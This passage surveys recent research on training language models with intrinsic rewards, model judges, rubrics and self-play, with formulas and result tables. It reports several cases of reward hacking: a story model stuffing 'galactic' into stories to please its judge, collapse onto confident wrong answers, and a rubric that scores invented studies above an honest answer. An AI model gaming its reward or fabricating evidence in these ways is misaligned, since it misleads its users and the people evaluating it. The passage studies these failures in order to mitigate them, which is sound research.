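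In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a recent Qwen model to write short stories, using scores from a judge that had learned from human preferences as the reward. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model's score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model's reasoning also changed, although the judge never scored it. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

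A galactic empire may suit any single story, so a judge that reads one story at a time can't detect that too many stories have one. Baldo and colleagues therefore had a second, larger model read 32 stories every five steps and identify habits that the judge seemed to reward. The larger model wrote a penalty for each habit it found, and a third model deducted points from later stories that showed the habit. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

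In a parallel experiment on counseling conversations, the researchers instead tried to fix the judge by retraining it on about 15,000 extra pairs in which the rejected reply showed one of the habits they had found. The counseling model learned mostly different habits, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell while the score the judge gave it kept rising.

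## Training a model on its own confidence

A training program can also use an intrinsic reward, which it computes only from the model's own probabilities or from agreement among the model's answers. This requires no answer key, rubric or judging prompt. On mathematics problems, intrinsic rewards at first work almost as well as rewards based on correct answers, but the model usually gets worse with longer training.

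The methods below all use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

### Rewarding agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the majority vote into a reward. The model writes 64 answers to a problem, and the program extracts the final result from each and finds the most common one. Then

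reward = 1 if an answer's final result is the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained each model on a test's questions, without the answers, then scored it on the same test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on the AIME. On a set of graduate-level science questions, none of the six models in the main comparison gained as much as 5 points, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4.

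*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a vote can pick the wrong answer. The model's most common answer may be wrong, and then drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick it. Or the sample may be too small, and a less common answer wins by chance. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the less common answer wins the vote 27% of the time with nine samples, but only about 5% of the time with 65.

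The vote also discards every answer except the most common one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex tasks the most common answer is not always right, so this reward can penalize the model for answering correctly.

### Rewarding certainty

Other methods look at the model's token probabilities, so they don't need a final result to count. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced one called Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty. If V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and p is the probability of a token at a given position, then

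self-certainty = average over positions of [−(1/V) × sum of log(V × p) over the vocabulary].

This is 0 when every token is equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates on a few tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The score at a position depends on how uneven the probabilities are there, not on which token the program drew. Related methods reward low entropy, another measure of how widely the probability is spread, or a high average log probability of the tokens drawn.

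Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three rewards. The table gives its scores in percent on hard mathematics, school mathematics, programming and AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

| Reward | Hard mathematics | School mathematics | Programming | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
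| Correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Majority vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 7.1 |

On mathematics, both intrinsic rewards came close to training on correct answers. Self-certainty also improved programming, although all the training problems were mathematical.

The gain in the last column doesn't show that confidence identifies good open-ended answers, because training on correct answers to mathematics problems raised the same score almost as much. The untrained model was poor at following instructions, and any of the three rewards may have taught it to give complete, orderly responses.

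### Sharpening

Sharpening, the process in Fu and colleagues' theorem, adds no new information, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how it can still improve a model's answers. A model may contain a good answer that it rarely produces, because it writes one token at a time and can't look ahead.

Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it is equally likely to continue in either of two ways, and after B, it always continues the same way. The most likely complete answer starts with B and has a probability of 40%, while the two that start with A have 30% each. But a program that picks the most likely token at each step starts with A, so it misses the most likely answer. This is another reason judging can be easier than generating, since computing the probability of a finished answer is easy,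 while finding the most likely long answer can require an impractical amount of searching.

Like Fu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues use the log probability of the whole answer as the score in their theorems. Their definition of sharpening would also cover a score that the model gives when prompted to judge an answer, though they didn't test one.

Sharpening improves a model's answers only if the answers it considers more likely are also better. The researchers tested this by having models write up to 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. The selected answers were more accurate than single random draws for every model and task. The results were mixed when compared with always taking the most likely next token. Each model gained on at least one task, but accuracy sometimes fell as the number of answers grew. GPT-3.5's most probable answers to school mathematics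 questions tended to be short and leave out the reasoning.

Training on the selected answers also raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5 Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% of its starting value on hard mathematics, but by only 2% on school mathematics. These figures come from the best point in each training run.

### How the favorite answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where training on the majority vote leads. Several of them had also developed TTRL. In their analysis, each round of training tries to maximize

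average reward − β × (divergence of the new model from the old one),

where the divergence measures how differently the two models distribute their probability, and β sets the penalty for changing. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β).

The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, so this multiplies the majority answer's probability by e^(1/β) and every other answer's by 1, before the program rescales them to add up to 1. If the majority answer has a share p, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p). The rescaling cancels out of the odds, which leaves

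new odds = old odds × e^(1/β).

This is an upper limit for one round, because actual training moves only part of the way to the best solution. If the majority answer stays the same for k rounds, its odds grow by at most a factor of e^(k/β).

With β = 1, each round can multiply an answer's odds by up to 2.72, so an answer with a share of 0.40 can rise to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 in three rounds. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. If that answer is wrong and the right one starts with a share of 0.35, the right one falls to 0.04 over the same three rounds.

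He and colleagues prove that the most common answer's share approaches 100%, assuming that the same answer always stays the most common and that every round makes some minimum progress. They checked this by training on four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 answers per round so that chance had little effect on the vote. The most common answer never changed, and in one case its share rose from 7% to 99% in 50 rounds.

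The result also depends on updating the old model after every round. If the penalty always measured divergence from the original model, the odds could rise by a factor of at most e^(1/β) in total, and the answer in the example would stop at 0.64. In practice, developers set β so low that this limit hardly matters. The researchers tried a β of 0.005, which would let the odds rise by a factor of up to e^200. That penalty delayed the model's eventual decline by only about 40 training steps, and most of their experiments used no penalty. Small training steps, rather than β, kept the majority answer from taking over at once.

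The theorem covers only the majority vote. The researchers sketch a proof for several other intrinsic rewards, and the proof relies on the reward rising with the probability of the answer. Self-certainty doesn't satisfy this condition, and they leave its analysis open.

He and colleagues tested TTRL on a set of competition problems. Single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time, while a majority vote among 1,024 answers from the original model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was right 50.8% of the time. The trained model could hardly have beaten that vote if the majority had never changed on any problem, so the majority must have changed from wrong to right on some of them. The theorem treats each problem separately, but a model that trains on many problems at once can learn something from one that helps with another.

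### Early gains and later collapse

To see how long such gains last, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three competitions. At first, training on the majority vote matched or beat training on correct answers. As training continued, the model's answers to the same problem became more consistent but less accurate.

The researchers then tested five intrinsic rewards while varying the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty and number of answers per problem. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. In the most stable setting they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

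The rewards failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote answers that were too short, because that probability is a product of token probabilities and each extra token lowers it. Rewards that averaged certainty over all tokens led the model to repeat itself, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with majority vote and self-certainty. In some single-pass runs, training on self-certainty neither caused a collapse nor improved the model much, so the researchers' claim that performance rises and then falls under every intrinsic reward goes a little beyond their evidence.

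The model collapsed sooner when more answers were included in each vote. With 32 answers per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, but with 8 it completed the whole pass without collapsing. This fits the theorem, because in a larger sample another answer is less likely to win a round by chance and interrupt the majority answer's rise.

Larger models didn't take longer to collapse, and the 4B version of Qwen3 collapsed sooner than the 1.7B version. A model's earlier training mattered more than its size. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 when it started as a raw language model, but later when it had already learned from example answers. A small Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning didn't collapse during the experiment, and the share of its rewards that were correct stayed above 80%.

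He and colleagues suggest using the time a model takes to collapse as a low-compute test of how much it would gain from training on correct answers. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more. The researchers say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the correct ones. A developer without an answer key would see the reward rise but couldn't tell when the model had reached that point.

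### Training on one problem at a time

The rise in accuracy could mean that the model corrects its mistakes, or only that it gives its most common answer more often. To examine this, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, with the average log probability of its tokens as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

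Training on one problem can still help with another. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-reward answer was usually wrong, trained the model on each, and tested it on two other problems. The model's answers to both went from wrong to right. But the same had happened when the model trained on them alone, so these two problems were unusually likely to benefit from sharpening.

A broader experiment gives better evidence of transfer. The researchers selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and trained it on the majority vote, yet its scores on two competitions rose. The model can't have gained by learning the right answers to the training problems, because it was soon rewarded almost entirely for wrong ones. According to He and colleagues, *No Free Lunch* (Zhang et al., 2025) attributes such early gains to learning the correct output format, and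 the later decline to losing the connecting words that express uncertainty and help a model reason.

Training sets this small also prevented collapse. Over 600 steps, the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the 40 questions of one competition improved its scores on that competition and on another. The researchers think training on a few problems changes the model only locally. They found that the model diverged twice as much from the original with 512 problems as with 32. This may be why TTRL, which trains on short tests, reported such good results.

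He and colleagues call this use of intrinsic rewards safe, by which they mean that the model keeps its general ability. The model can still become certain of wrong answers to the questions it trains on. In the experiment with 32 wrong majorities, the vote picked no correct answers after step 100.

### Adding a check

Voting can't correct an answer that is popular but wrong, and rewarding that answer increases its share of the vote from round to round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem and uses an outside tool to check answers before they count, since a calculation can correct such errors.

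He and colleagues had a model check its own solutions to a puzzle called Countdown, in which the player combines a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Finding a solution takes a search, but checking one takes only a short calculation. The model's verdict on each solution was used as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found incorrect solutions that passed its own check. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. A version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions went from just over 60% correct to more than 80%.

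The researchers count this check as an external reward because the rules of arithmetic determine the right verdict. But the model did the arithmetic, so its mistakes could make the reward wrong. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, a model also judged its own mathematics, and its accuracy collapsed during a long training run. Countdown may be more robust because checking an answer is much easier than finding one and the prompt lists what to verify. However, the raw language model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts the researchers tried.

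### What carries over to open-ended tasks

All these experiments use tasks with fixed answers. The study by He and colleagues explicitly excludes general self-rewarding methods, such as the one Yuan and colleagues used to train Llama 2 on the scores it gave its own answers. The findings about when the collapse happens and whether small training sets are safe may therefore not apply to essays or research ideas.

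The formula for a round of training does apply, because it doesn't require a correct answer. For any fixed reward, the best solution multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by

e^((reward of A − reward of B) ÷ β).

EMPO, an existing method, groups answers by meaning and rewards each one in proportion to the size of its group. Suppose 70% of a model's metaphors for time describe a river and 5% use one unusual image. If the program rewards only the largest group and β is 1, three full rounds raise the river's share to 98% and reduce the unusual image's share to about 0.3%. Song and colleagues' models lost rare answers in a similar way. When the goal is original ideas, this loss is harmful even if the most common answer is good.

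### Confident writing and bland writing

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, tested a confidence reward on writing. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 10,000 examples of good writing to produce what they call a specialist model. They then trained it further, and the reward was the average log probability per token that a frozen copy of the specialist gave to its output. This reward is designed to favor predictable text, the preference that Nik Khah and Bahreini had looked for in judges.

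The training raised eight of nine benchmark scores, but the writing became more uniform. The entropy of the model's predictions fell steadily, and in the sample texts the model often used more words and repeated stock phrases. The researchers call this triviality bias. They report that scores rose and then fell in the mathematics experiments, but they report no such decline here, so the blandness appeared alongside the higher scores.

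The bias comes from the reward, which is highest when each token is the one to which the specialist assigns the highest probability. Unless the model is penalized for changing, its best strategy is to choose that token every time. Freezing the specialist stops the reward from shifting as the model changes, but it doesn't remove this incentive.

Wang and colleagues' correction compares the specialist with the general model it came from. If s is the probability the specialist gives a token and b is the probability the general model gives it, then

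corrected reward = log s + k × (1 − s)^λ × log(s ÷ b).

The last factor is positive when the specialist assigns the token a higher probability than the general model does. The factor (1 − s)^λ shrinks the correction for tokens to which the specialist assigns a probability near 1, so the model gains little from obvious words. The researchers set k to 3 and λ to 2. The table shows the calculation for three invented cases.

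| Token | s | b | Confidence reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious to both models | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Much likelier for the specialist | 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.20 | 1.43 |
| Likelier for the general model | 0.30 | 0.40 | −1.20 | −1.63 |

With the confidence reward, the obvious token scores highest and the other two are tied. The correction puts the specialist's characteristic token first.

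The next table gives some of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the long texts and the literature and arts tasks, and GPT-4o scored the other two columns.

| Stage of training | Long texts | Open-ended questions | Creative and other long-form text | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.7 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 54.0 |
| After examples of good writing | 83.1 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 63.1 |
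| Then confidence reward | 84.5 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| Then corrected reward, instead | 86.3 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 67.8 |

The corrected reward beat the confidence reward on all nine scores, and entropy still fell, but more slowly. Both parts of the formula were necessary. When the researchers removed log s and kept only the correction, the score for long texts dropped to 76.2, well below its level at the start of this stage of training.

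The researchers also compared how each reward scored ordinary sentences and those that a panel of three AI models had chosen as outstanding from 10,000 texts. Under the confidence reward, outstanding sentences averaged −1.11, slightly lower than the −1.08 for ordinary ones. Under the corrected reward, outstanding sentences averaged −0.80 and ordinary ones −0.93. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring sentences in each text, taking as many as the panel had chosen. This selection included 21% of the panel's choices under the confidence reward and 36% under the corrected reward.

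These results suggest that a model's confidence is a poor guide to which sentences stand out, at least as judged by other models. No human readers rated the texts, and nobody measured their originality. Model judges may also favor the polished style of the training examples.

Only the reward calculation in Wang and colleagues' method is free of external supervision, though they describe the whole method that way. The specialist differs from the general model because it trained on selected writing, so the ratio s ÷ b carries information from those texts. During reinforcement learning, the program also compared the model's eight drafts for each prompt with a reference text from the same collection. The correction therefore steers the model toward writing that someone had already judged good, and it would probably do little for kinds of ideas the collection doesn't contain.

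## Models that write their own open-ended tasks and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers earn the same reward. Training therefore needs a steady supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. In self-play, the model writes these problems itself. Researchers applied self-play to mathematics and programming in 2025, and in 2026 several groups tried to extend it to open-ended tasks.

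### Self-play with checkable answers

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, a proposer receives a topic, such as algebra word problems, and writes a problem for a solver. The solver tries the problem several times and earns a reward when its answer matches the majority. The proposer earns a reward when the problem is neither too easy nor too difficult. For programming, the proposer can write tests, and a computer runs the solver's program against them instead of taking a vote. Of two other systems from 2025, R-Zero uses a vote and Absolute Zero runs code. Voting can reinforce a mistake that most attempts share because, unlike running code, it provides no external signal.

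Skill gained this way may not carry over to other tasks. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used R-Zero to train the raw Qwen3 8B language model. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 7.2% to 13.3%. But the share of requests it followed completely fell from 43.1% to 37.6% on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as word limits.

A proposer could easily write essay questions, but a computer couldn't check the essays by running them as code or counting matching answers. The proposer would also have to write the reward, usually as a rubric. A bad rubric trains the solver on wrong verdicts and gives the proposer a wrong estimate of the task's difficulty. If one model writes the question, the rubric and the answer, the rubric may reward only things the model would have written anyway.

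### Rewarding hints that change the answer

G-Zero, published in May 2026, uses hints instead of a rubric. The proposer writes a request and a short hint for answering it, and the generator answers without seeing the hint. The program then calculates how likely that same answer would have been with the hint in the prompt. For an answer of T tokens,

Hint-δ = (1 ÷ T) × sum over tokens of [log p(token | request) − log p(token | request and hint)],

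where both probabilities also depend on the answer's earlier tokens. A positive value means that the hint made the original answer less likely. Among the pairs used to train Qwen3 8B in the first round, Hint-δ averaged 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the type of task. At those values, the hint makes a typical token about 4% to 6% less likely.

The proposer's reward is Hint-δ minus penalties for long hints and repetitive questions. The generator then answers each request with and without the hint. DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer when it sees only the request, so if the hints are good, it learns to give better answers without them.

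However, a hint can shift the model's predictions a lot without improving the answer. An instruction to reply in rhyme could do this, and so could a false fact. The proposer is prompted to write hints that improve the response, but the reward doesn't measure whether they do. The researchers prove a guarantee for an idealized version of the method, but it weakens as more of the preferred answers are actually worse. The proof therefore relies on the assumption that most hints help.

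The researchers train the proposer to produce large values of Hint-δ, but then discard the half of the pairs with the highest values, partly because those hints may give the answer away. In a one-round test with Qwen3 8B, training on the lower half raised the average of seven scores by 1.0 point, compared with 0.7 for all the pairs and 0.1 for the upper half. The upper half gave the best score for open-ended requests, though the differences were small.

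G-Zero uses no documents or stronger model in training, so it comes closest to testing whether a model can improve its open-ended answers on its own. After two rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, while Qwen3 8B's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. A much larger model, Qwen3 235B, judged these answers. Qwen3 8B's largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, from 7.2% to 12.4%, although only about a tenth of its training pairs were mathematical.

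### Taking tasks and rubrics from documents

A document can give the judge information that the generator lacks. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called POP. A model reads a passage, such as part of a medical article, and writes a question and a reference answer. It then answers the question 32 times without the passage. Given the passage again, it writes a rubric of up to five criteria, including correct facts from the passage where possible. The same model grades the answers with this rubric, and DPO trains it to prefer the highest-scoring answers to the lowest-scoring ones.

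The researchers tested POP on two versions of Qwen2.5 7B, the raw model and the assistant made from it. On 500 medical questions from HealthBench, the raw model's score rose from 26.7 to 29.6 and the assistant's from 40.4 to 41.1. On a creative writing benchmark, the raw model's score rose from 42.3 to 44.3 and the assistant's from 59.8 to 62.6. GPT-4.1 mini graded both tests, and for HealthBench it used rubrics written by human experts.

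The passage mattered little for judging. When the rubric writer could not see it, the raw model still scored about 29 on HealthBench. The judge's rankings correlated at 0.34 with a stronger model's rankings when the judge used the passage and at 0.33 when it didn't. In a separate test without passages, the judge's rankings correlated at only 0.27 with those a model made using HealthBench's expert rubrics.

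As in the meta-rewarding experiments, such a weak judge can still choose useful training pairs. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for best-of-n, a judge with a correlation of 0.27 puts two random answers in the right order about 59% of the time. About 11 answers per medical question survived the raw model's filtering. If the judge picks the highest- and lowest-scoring of 11 answers, the higher-scoring one is better about 73% of the time under the same assumptions. The researchers measured 79% against the expert rubrics, but they counted ties as correct. A weak judge's ability to choose useful pairs may also be why having a stronger model write the rubrics and grade the answers didn't noticeably improve the results.

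Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, also train the model that writes the tasks. It starts from a Wikipedia article, searches for related material, and writes a question or an assignment. A frozen copy of the original model writes a rubric from the article. The solver never receives the article, so it has to search for the information it needs. The task writer is rewarded for tasks of medium difficulty:

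difficulty reward = 1 − 2 × |average rubric score − 0.5|.

A task's reward is 1 when the solver's average score is 0.5, 0.6 when the average is 0.7, and 0 when the solver always fails or always completes the task. Each task must also pass a check that it is relevant to the article and names things the solver can look up.

The researchers trained three models for three rounds and tested them on eight open-ended benchmarks, with GPT-5.4 mini as the grader. The last column of the table gives the scores after training on about 9,000 prompts that other researchers had collected.

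| Model | Before training | SCOPE, round 1 | SCOPE, round 3 | Collected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

For two of the models, more than half of the gain came in the first round, when they were still learning how to use the search tool. To measure how much searching and writing each contributed to the later gains, the researchers combined Qwen3 8B's searches from one round with its answer writing from another. Both skills improved after the first round. On a set of research questions, the third-round writing added 3.5 points to the first-round result, and the third-round searches added 2.2.

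Training made Qwen3 8B worse when either the relevance checks or the penalty for long answers was removed. Without the relevance checks, the task writer drifted towards generic tasks, and the model finished at 37.4, slightly below its starting score. Without the length penalty, it fell to 32.8, having cut its reasoning short to make room for longer answers, which the judge tended to prefer. When the researchers stopped training the task writer after the first round, the tasks became too easy and the solver reached only 40.5.

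The size of the model writing the rubrics mattered more than the size of the model applying them. Changing the grader from 4B to 32B moved the score by at most 0.7 points, but using a 4B model to write the rubrics lowered it by 2.8. The small model's rubrics often left out facts from the article, so almost any answer on the right topic could meet them.

### Attacking a rubric before using it

Even a detailed rubric can reward a bad answer. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-written rubric that required named studies with sample sizes, although no trials had addressed the question. An answer with invented studies scored 0.69, while an honest answer that said there were no trials scored 0.14.

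Their method, published in October, looks for such flaws before training. A model acting as an adversary reads a new rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't score at least 0.20 higher, the model rewrites the task and rubric, and the adversary tries again. New criteria must separate the two answers by rewarding something only the honest answer contains or penalizing something only the useless one contains. For example, one rubric gave credit for mentioning the clinical significance of a missed chest injury. The repaired version required the answer to state how often such injuries compress structures in the chest.

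Nearly 99% of the model-written rubrics failed the first attack. In the main run, which used a 9B model, rewriting the rubrics at most twice cut the useless answer's average lead over the honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01. Only 22% of the repaired rubrics gave the honest answer the required lead, but the researchers also trained on the rest to keep the tasks varied. Another part of the program regularly rewrites the instructions for creating tasks, based on the flaws it has found and the solver's mistakes.

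The researchers tested the method on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by doctors, each with a doctor's rubric. GPT-5.4 graded the responses using those rubrics, and the table shows the scores multiplied by 100. The middle column shows the model's scores after it trained on its own tasks and rubrics without the repairs or the rewritten instructions.

| Setting | Before training | Ordinary self-play | Full method |
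|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, with a GPT teacher | 31.5 | 40.3 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with a GPT teacher | 35.6 | 38.2 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B in every role | 32.0 | 35.2 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B as judge, without retrieval | 24.7 | 29.4 | 35.6 |

The third row shows that the method doesn't need a stronger model during training. It still relies on outside information. The 9B model could search medical sources and the web, and without retrieval the method's advantage over ordinary self-play was only half as large.

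The adversary accounts for a small part of the improvement. In the first setting, with GPT-5.5 as the grader, ordinary self-play scored 42.4. Rewriting the instructions raised this to 50.6, and adding the adversary raised it to 53.3. Nearly all of the combined gain came from writing tasks such as discharge summaries, where the score rose from 19.9 to 59.0. The score on consultation and research questions rose by half a point.

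The model never trained on the benchmark's tasks, but the program had the benchmark's scoring formula and compared the generated tasks with the benchmark on measures such as the number of criteria. Some of the gain may come from learning the benchmark's format. That can't explain the whole gain, because the 27B model's score also rose from 18.9 to 25.5 on a separate set of finance and legal tasks, where ordinary self-play added only 1.2 points.

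Besides using the adversary's two answers to look for flaws, the researchers collected 12,147 cases during training in which a rubric gave its highest score to an answer that a model comparing the answers without the rubric considered worse. A third model examined the causes. In 33% of cases, the top-scoring answer contained an error that no criterion penalized, and in 29% a criterion was too loosely worded. But in 17%, the rubric was right, or at least defensible, and the comparison was wrong. A loop that repairs its rubrics without outside help can therefore also change rubrics that were already good.

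### Revising the criteria without training

*Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that revises the judge's criteria and the harness (the prompts, memory and tools around the model) while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The method writes and tests its own measure of quality, but it doesn't generate tasks.

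The judge is a small program that combines scores on several criteria. To choose between candidate programs, the researchers take answers and damage a copy of each in one specific way, for instance by leaving out required content or adding an unsupported claim. A good program should score the original higher. If p is the share of pairs it gets right for one kind of damage, then

driving capacity = (2 × lowest p − 1) ÷ 4.

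A program that gets 95%, 90% and 60% right on three kinds of damage has a driving capacity of 0.05. One that gets 75% right on all three has a driving capacity of 0.125, so it ranks higher despite its lower average. The measure therefore favors a judge that does not do badly on any one kind of damage, at least among the kinds tested.

For each task, the model writes a draft, the judge identifies its weakest point, and the model makes one repair. The program returns the revised answer only if the judge scores it clearly higher than the draft. It stores a general lesson from each successful repair for later tasks. From time to time, it also proposes new judging programs and adopts one if it does better on the damaged pairs.

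Across six open-ended benchmarks, the final answers beat ordinary first answers 59.0% of the time with Qwen3 8B and 57.2% with Qwen3.8 27B, counting ties as half a win. When a simple model judge guided the repair instead, the figures were 48.0% and 46.9%, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. Nearly all of the gain came from repairing the current answer. On one benchmark, the full method won 58.3% of comparisons. It won 56.6% without updates to the judge, 56.7% without stored lessons, and 50.8% without repairs to the current answer.

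This method relies on other models throughout. A separate 35B model wrote the judging programs, scored the criteria and diagnosed the drafts. The first criteria came partly from comparing the model's answers with those of a larger model. For the 27B model, that larger model was Qwen3.5 397B, which also graded the final answers, so the judging program may have learned the grader's preferences. For Qwen3 8B, the comparison answers came from a different model and the gain was slightly larger, so this overlap can't explain the whole result.

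### How much the scores can show

The table lists what each method used from outside the model and who graded the open-ended answers in its main tests.

| Method | Outside information or help | Final grader |
|---|---|---|
| G-Zero | None beyond the researchers' prompts and filters | Qwen3 235B |
| POP | Medical articles, book descriptions and web text | GPT-4.1 mini, with expert rubrics for the medical test |
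| SCOPE | Wikipedia | GPT-5.4 mini |
| Recursive Reward Improvement | Medical sources and web search, plus a GPT teacher in some runs | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, or the 9B model itself in some runs, with doctors' rubrics |
| Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution | A separate judge and a larger comparison model | Qwen3.5 397B |

The doctors' rubrics provide the best evidence here, because people decided what a good answer should contain before the trained models wrote theirs. But a model still judged whether each answer met the criteria, and how closely such graders agree with experts has to be measured separately. Three of these methods also use rubrics for both training and testing, so, as with *Grad2Reward*, a higher score may not mean that doctors would prefer the answer. Doctors could help settle this by comparing answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

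Changing the grader is a weaker but useful check. When the 9B model filled every role in Dai and colleagues' method, the method beat ordinary self-play by 10.3 points on the model's own grades and by 12.3 points on GPT-5.4's. The gain was therefore not just the model favoring its own work, although two models can favor the same kind of answer.

Some tests didn't need a model judge. POP raised the assistant version of Qwen2.5 7B from 70.3% to 72.3% on IFEval. Xu and colleagues' method raised Qwen3 8B's average on three such tests, covering instruction following, mathematics and programming, from 36.1% to 38.5%. These gains can't come from writing answers that merely score well with a model judge, but following a word limit or solving an equation is a different skill from having a good idea.

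Most of the open-ended tests reward complete and accurate answers, which documents can help a model write. There is less evidence on originality. SCOPE's three models gained 3.5 to 5.4 points on creative writing, although GPT-5.4 mini was again the judge. POP raised both its models' overall creative writing scores, but neither model improved on the criterion for unsurprising or uncreative work.

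## Research ideas ranked by a model and carried out by experts

The surest way to judge a research idea is to carry it out, but that can take months. Before 2025, studies of ideas generated by models had done this for only one or two ideas at a time. Two linked studies from Stanford University did it on a larger scale. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a model write and rank thousands of ideas, and experts rated its top-ranked ideas as more novel than ideas from other researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out ideas of both kinds, and the model's ideas were no longer rated higher.

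### From 4,000 ideas to a shortlist

The 2024 study covered seven topics in language model research, including reducing social bias, writing code and estimating uncertainty. Every idea had to be a new way of prompting a model, because such projects have sometimes been influential and need little computing power.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, both generated and judged the ideas. For each topic, it searched a database of scientific papers and then wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas. Half of the prompts included ten of the papers it had found. The prompts also listed the titles of its earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.

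The model still repeated earlier ideas. The researchers used a separate program to score how similar the ideas were in meaning, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5%, were distinct. Each batch contained a smaller share of new ideas than the last, and the number of distinct ideas eventually stopped growing.

Even 200 may be too high a count of the different ideas. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" were counted separately because their similarity was 0.77, but both prompt a model to consider several answers at once, by analogy with a particle that is in several states.

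Duplicates could reduce the gain from picking the best of many ideas. With a perfect judge, the best of 4,000 independent ideas would be about 3.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 200 about 2.7. If the judge's scores correlated with quality at 0.3, its top pick from the 200 would be only 0.8 above average. A weak judge can therefore reduce the gain more than a high rate of duplication does.

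The model expanded the distinct ideas into full proposals and rejected any that it judged equivalent to a published paper, inconsistent, or in need of more labor or hardware than a typical university lab has. These checks removed only about 1% of the proposals. Expert reviewers later found some of the rest impractical, including one that required retraining a model with 176 billion weights.

### A tournament between proposals

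To choose a ranking method, Si and colleagues tested models on 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that makes its review scores public. The models were poor at predicting a paper's score or whether it was accepted, but better at comparing papers. When shown an accepted and a rejected paper, both rewritten as proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%.

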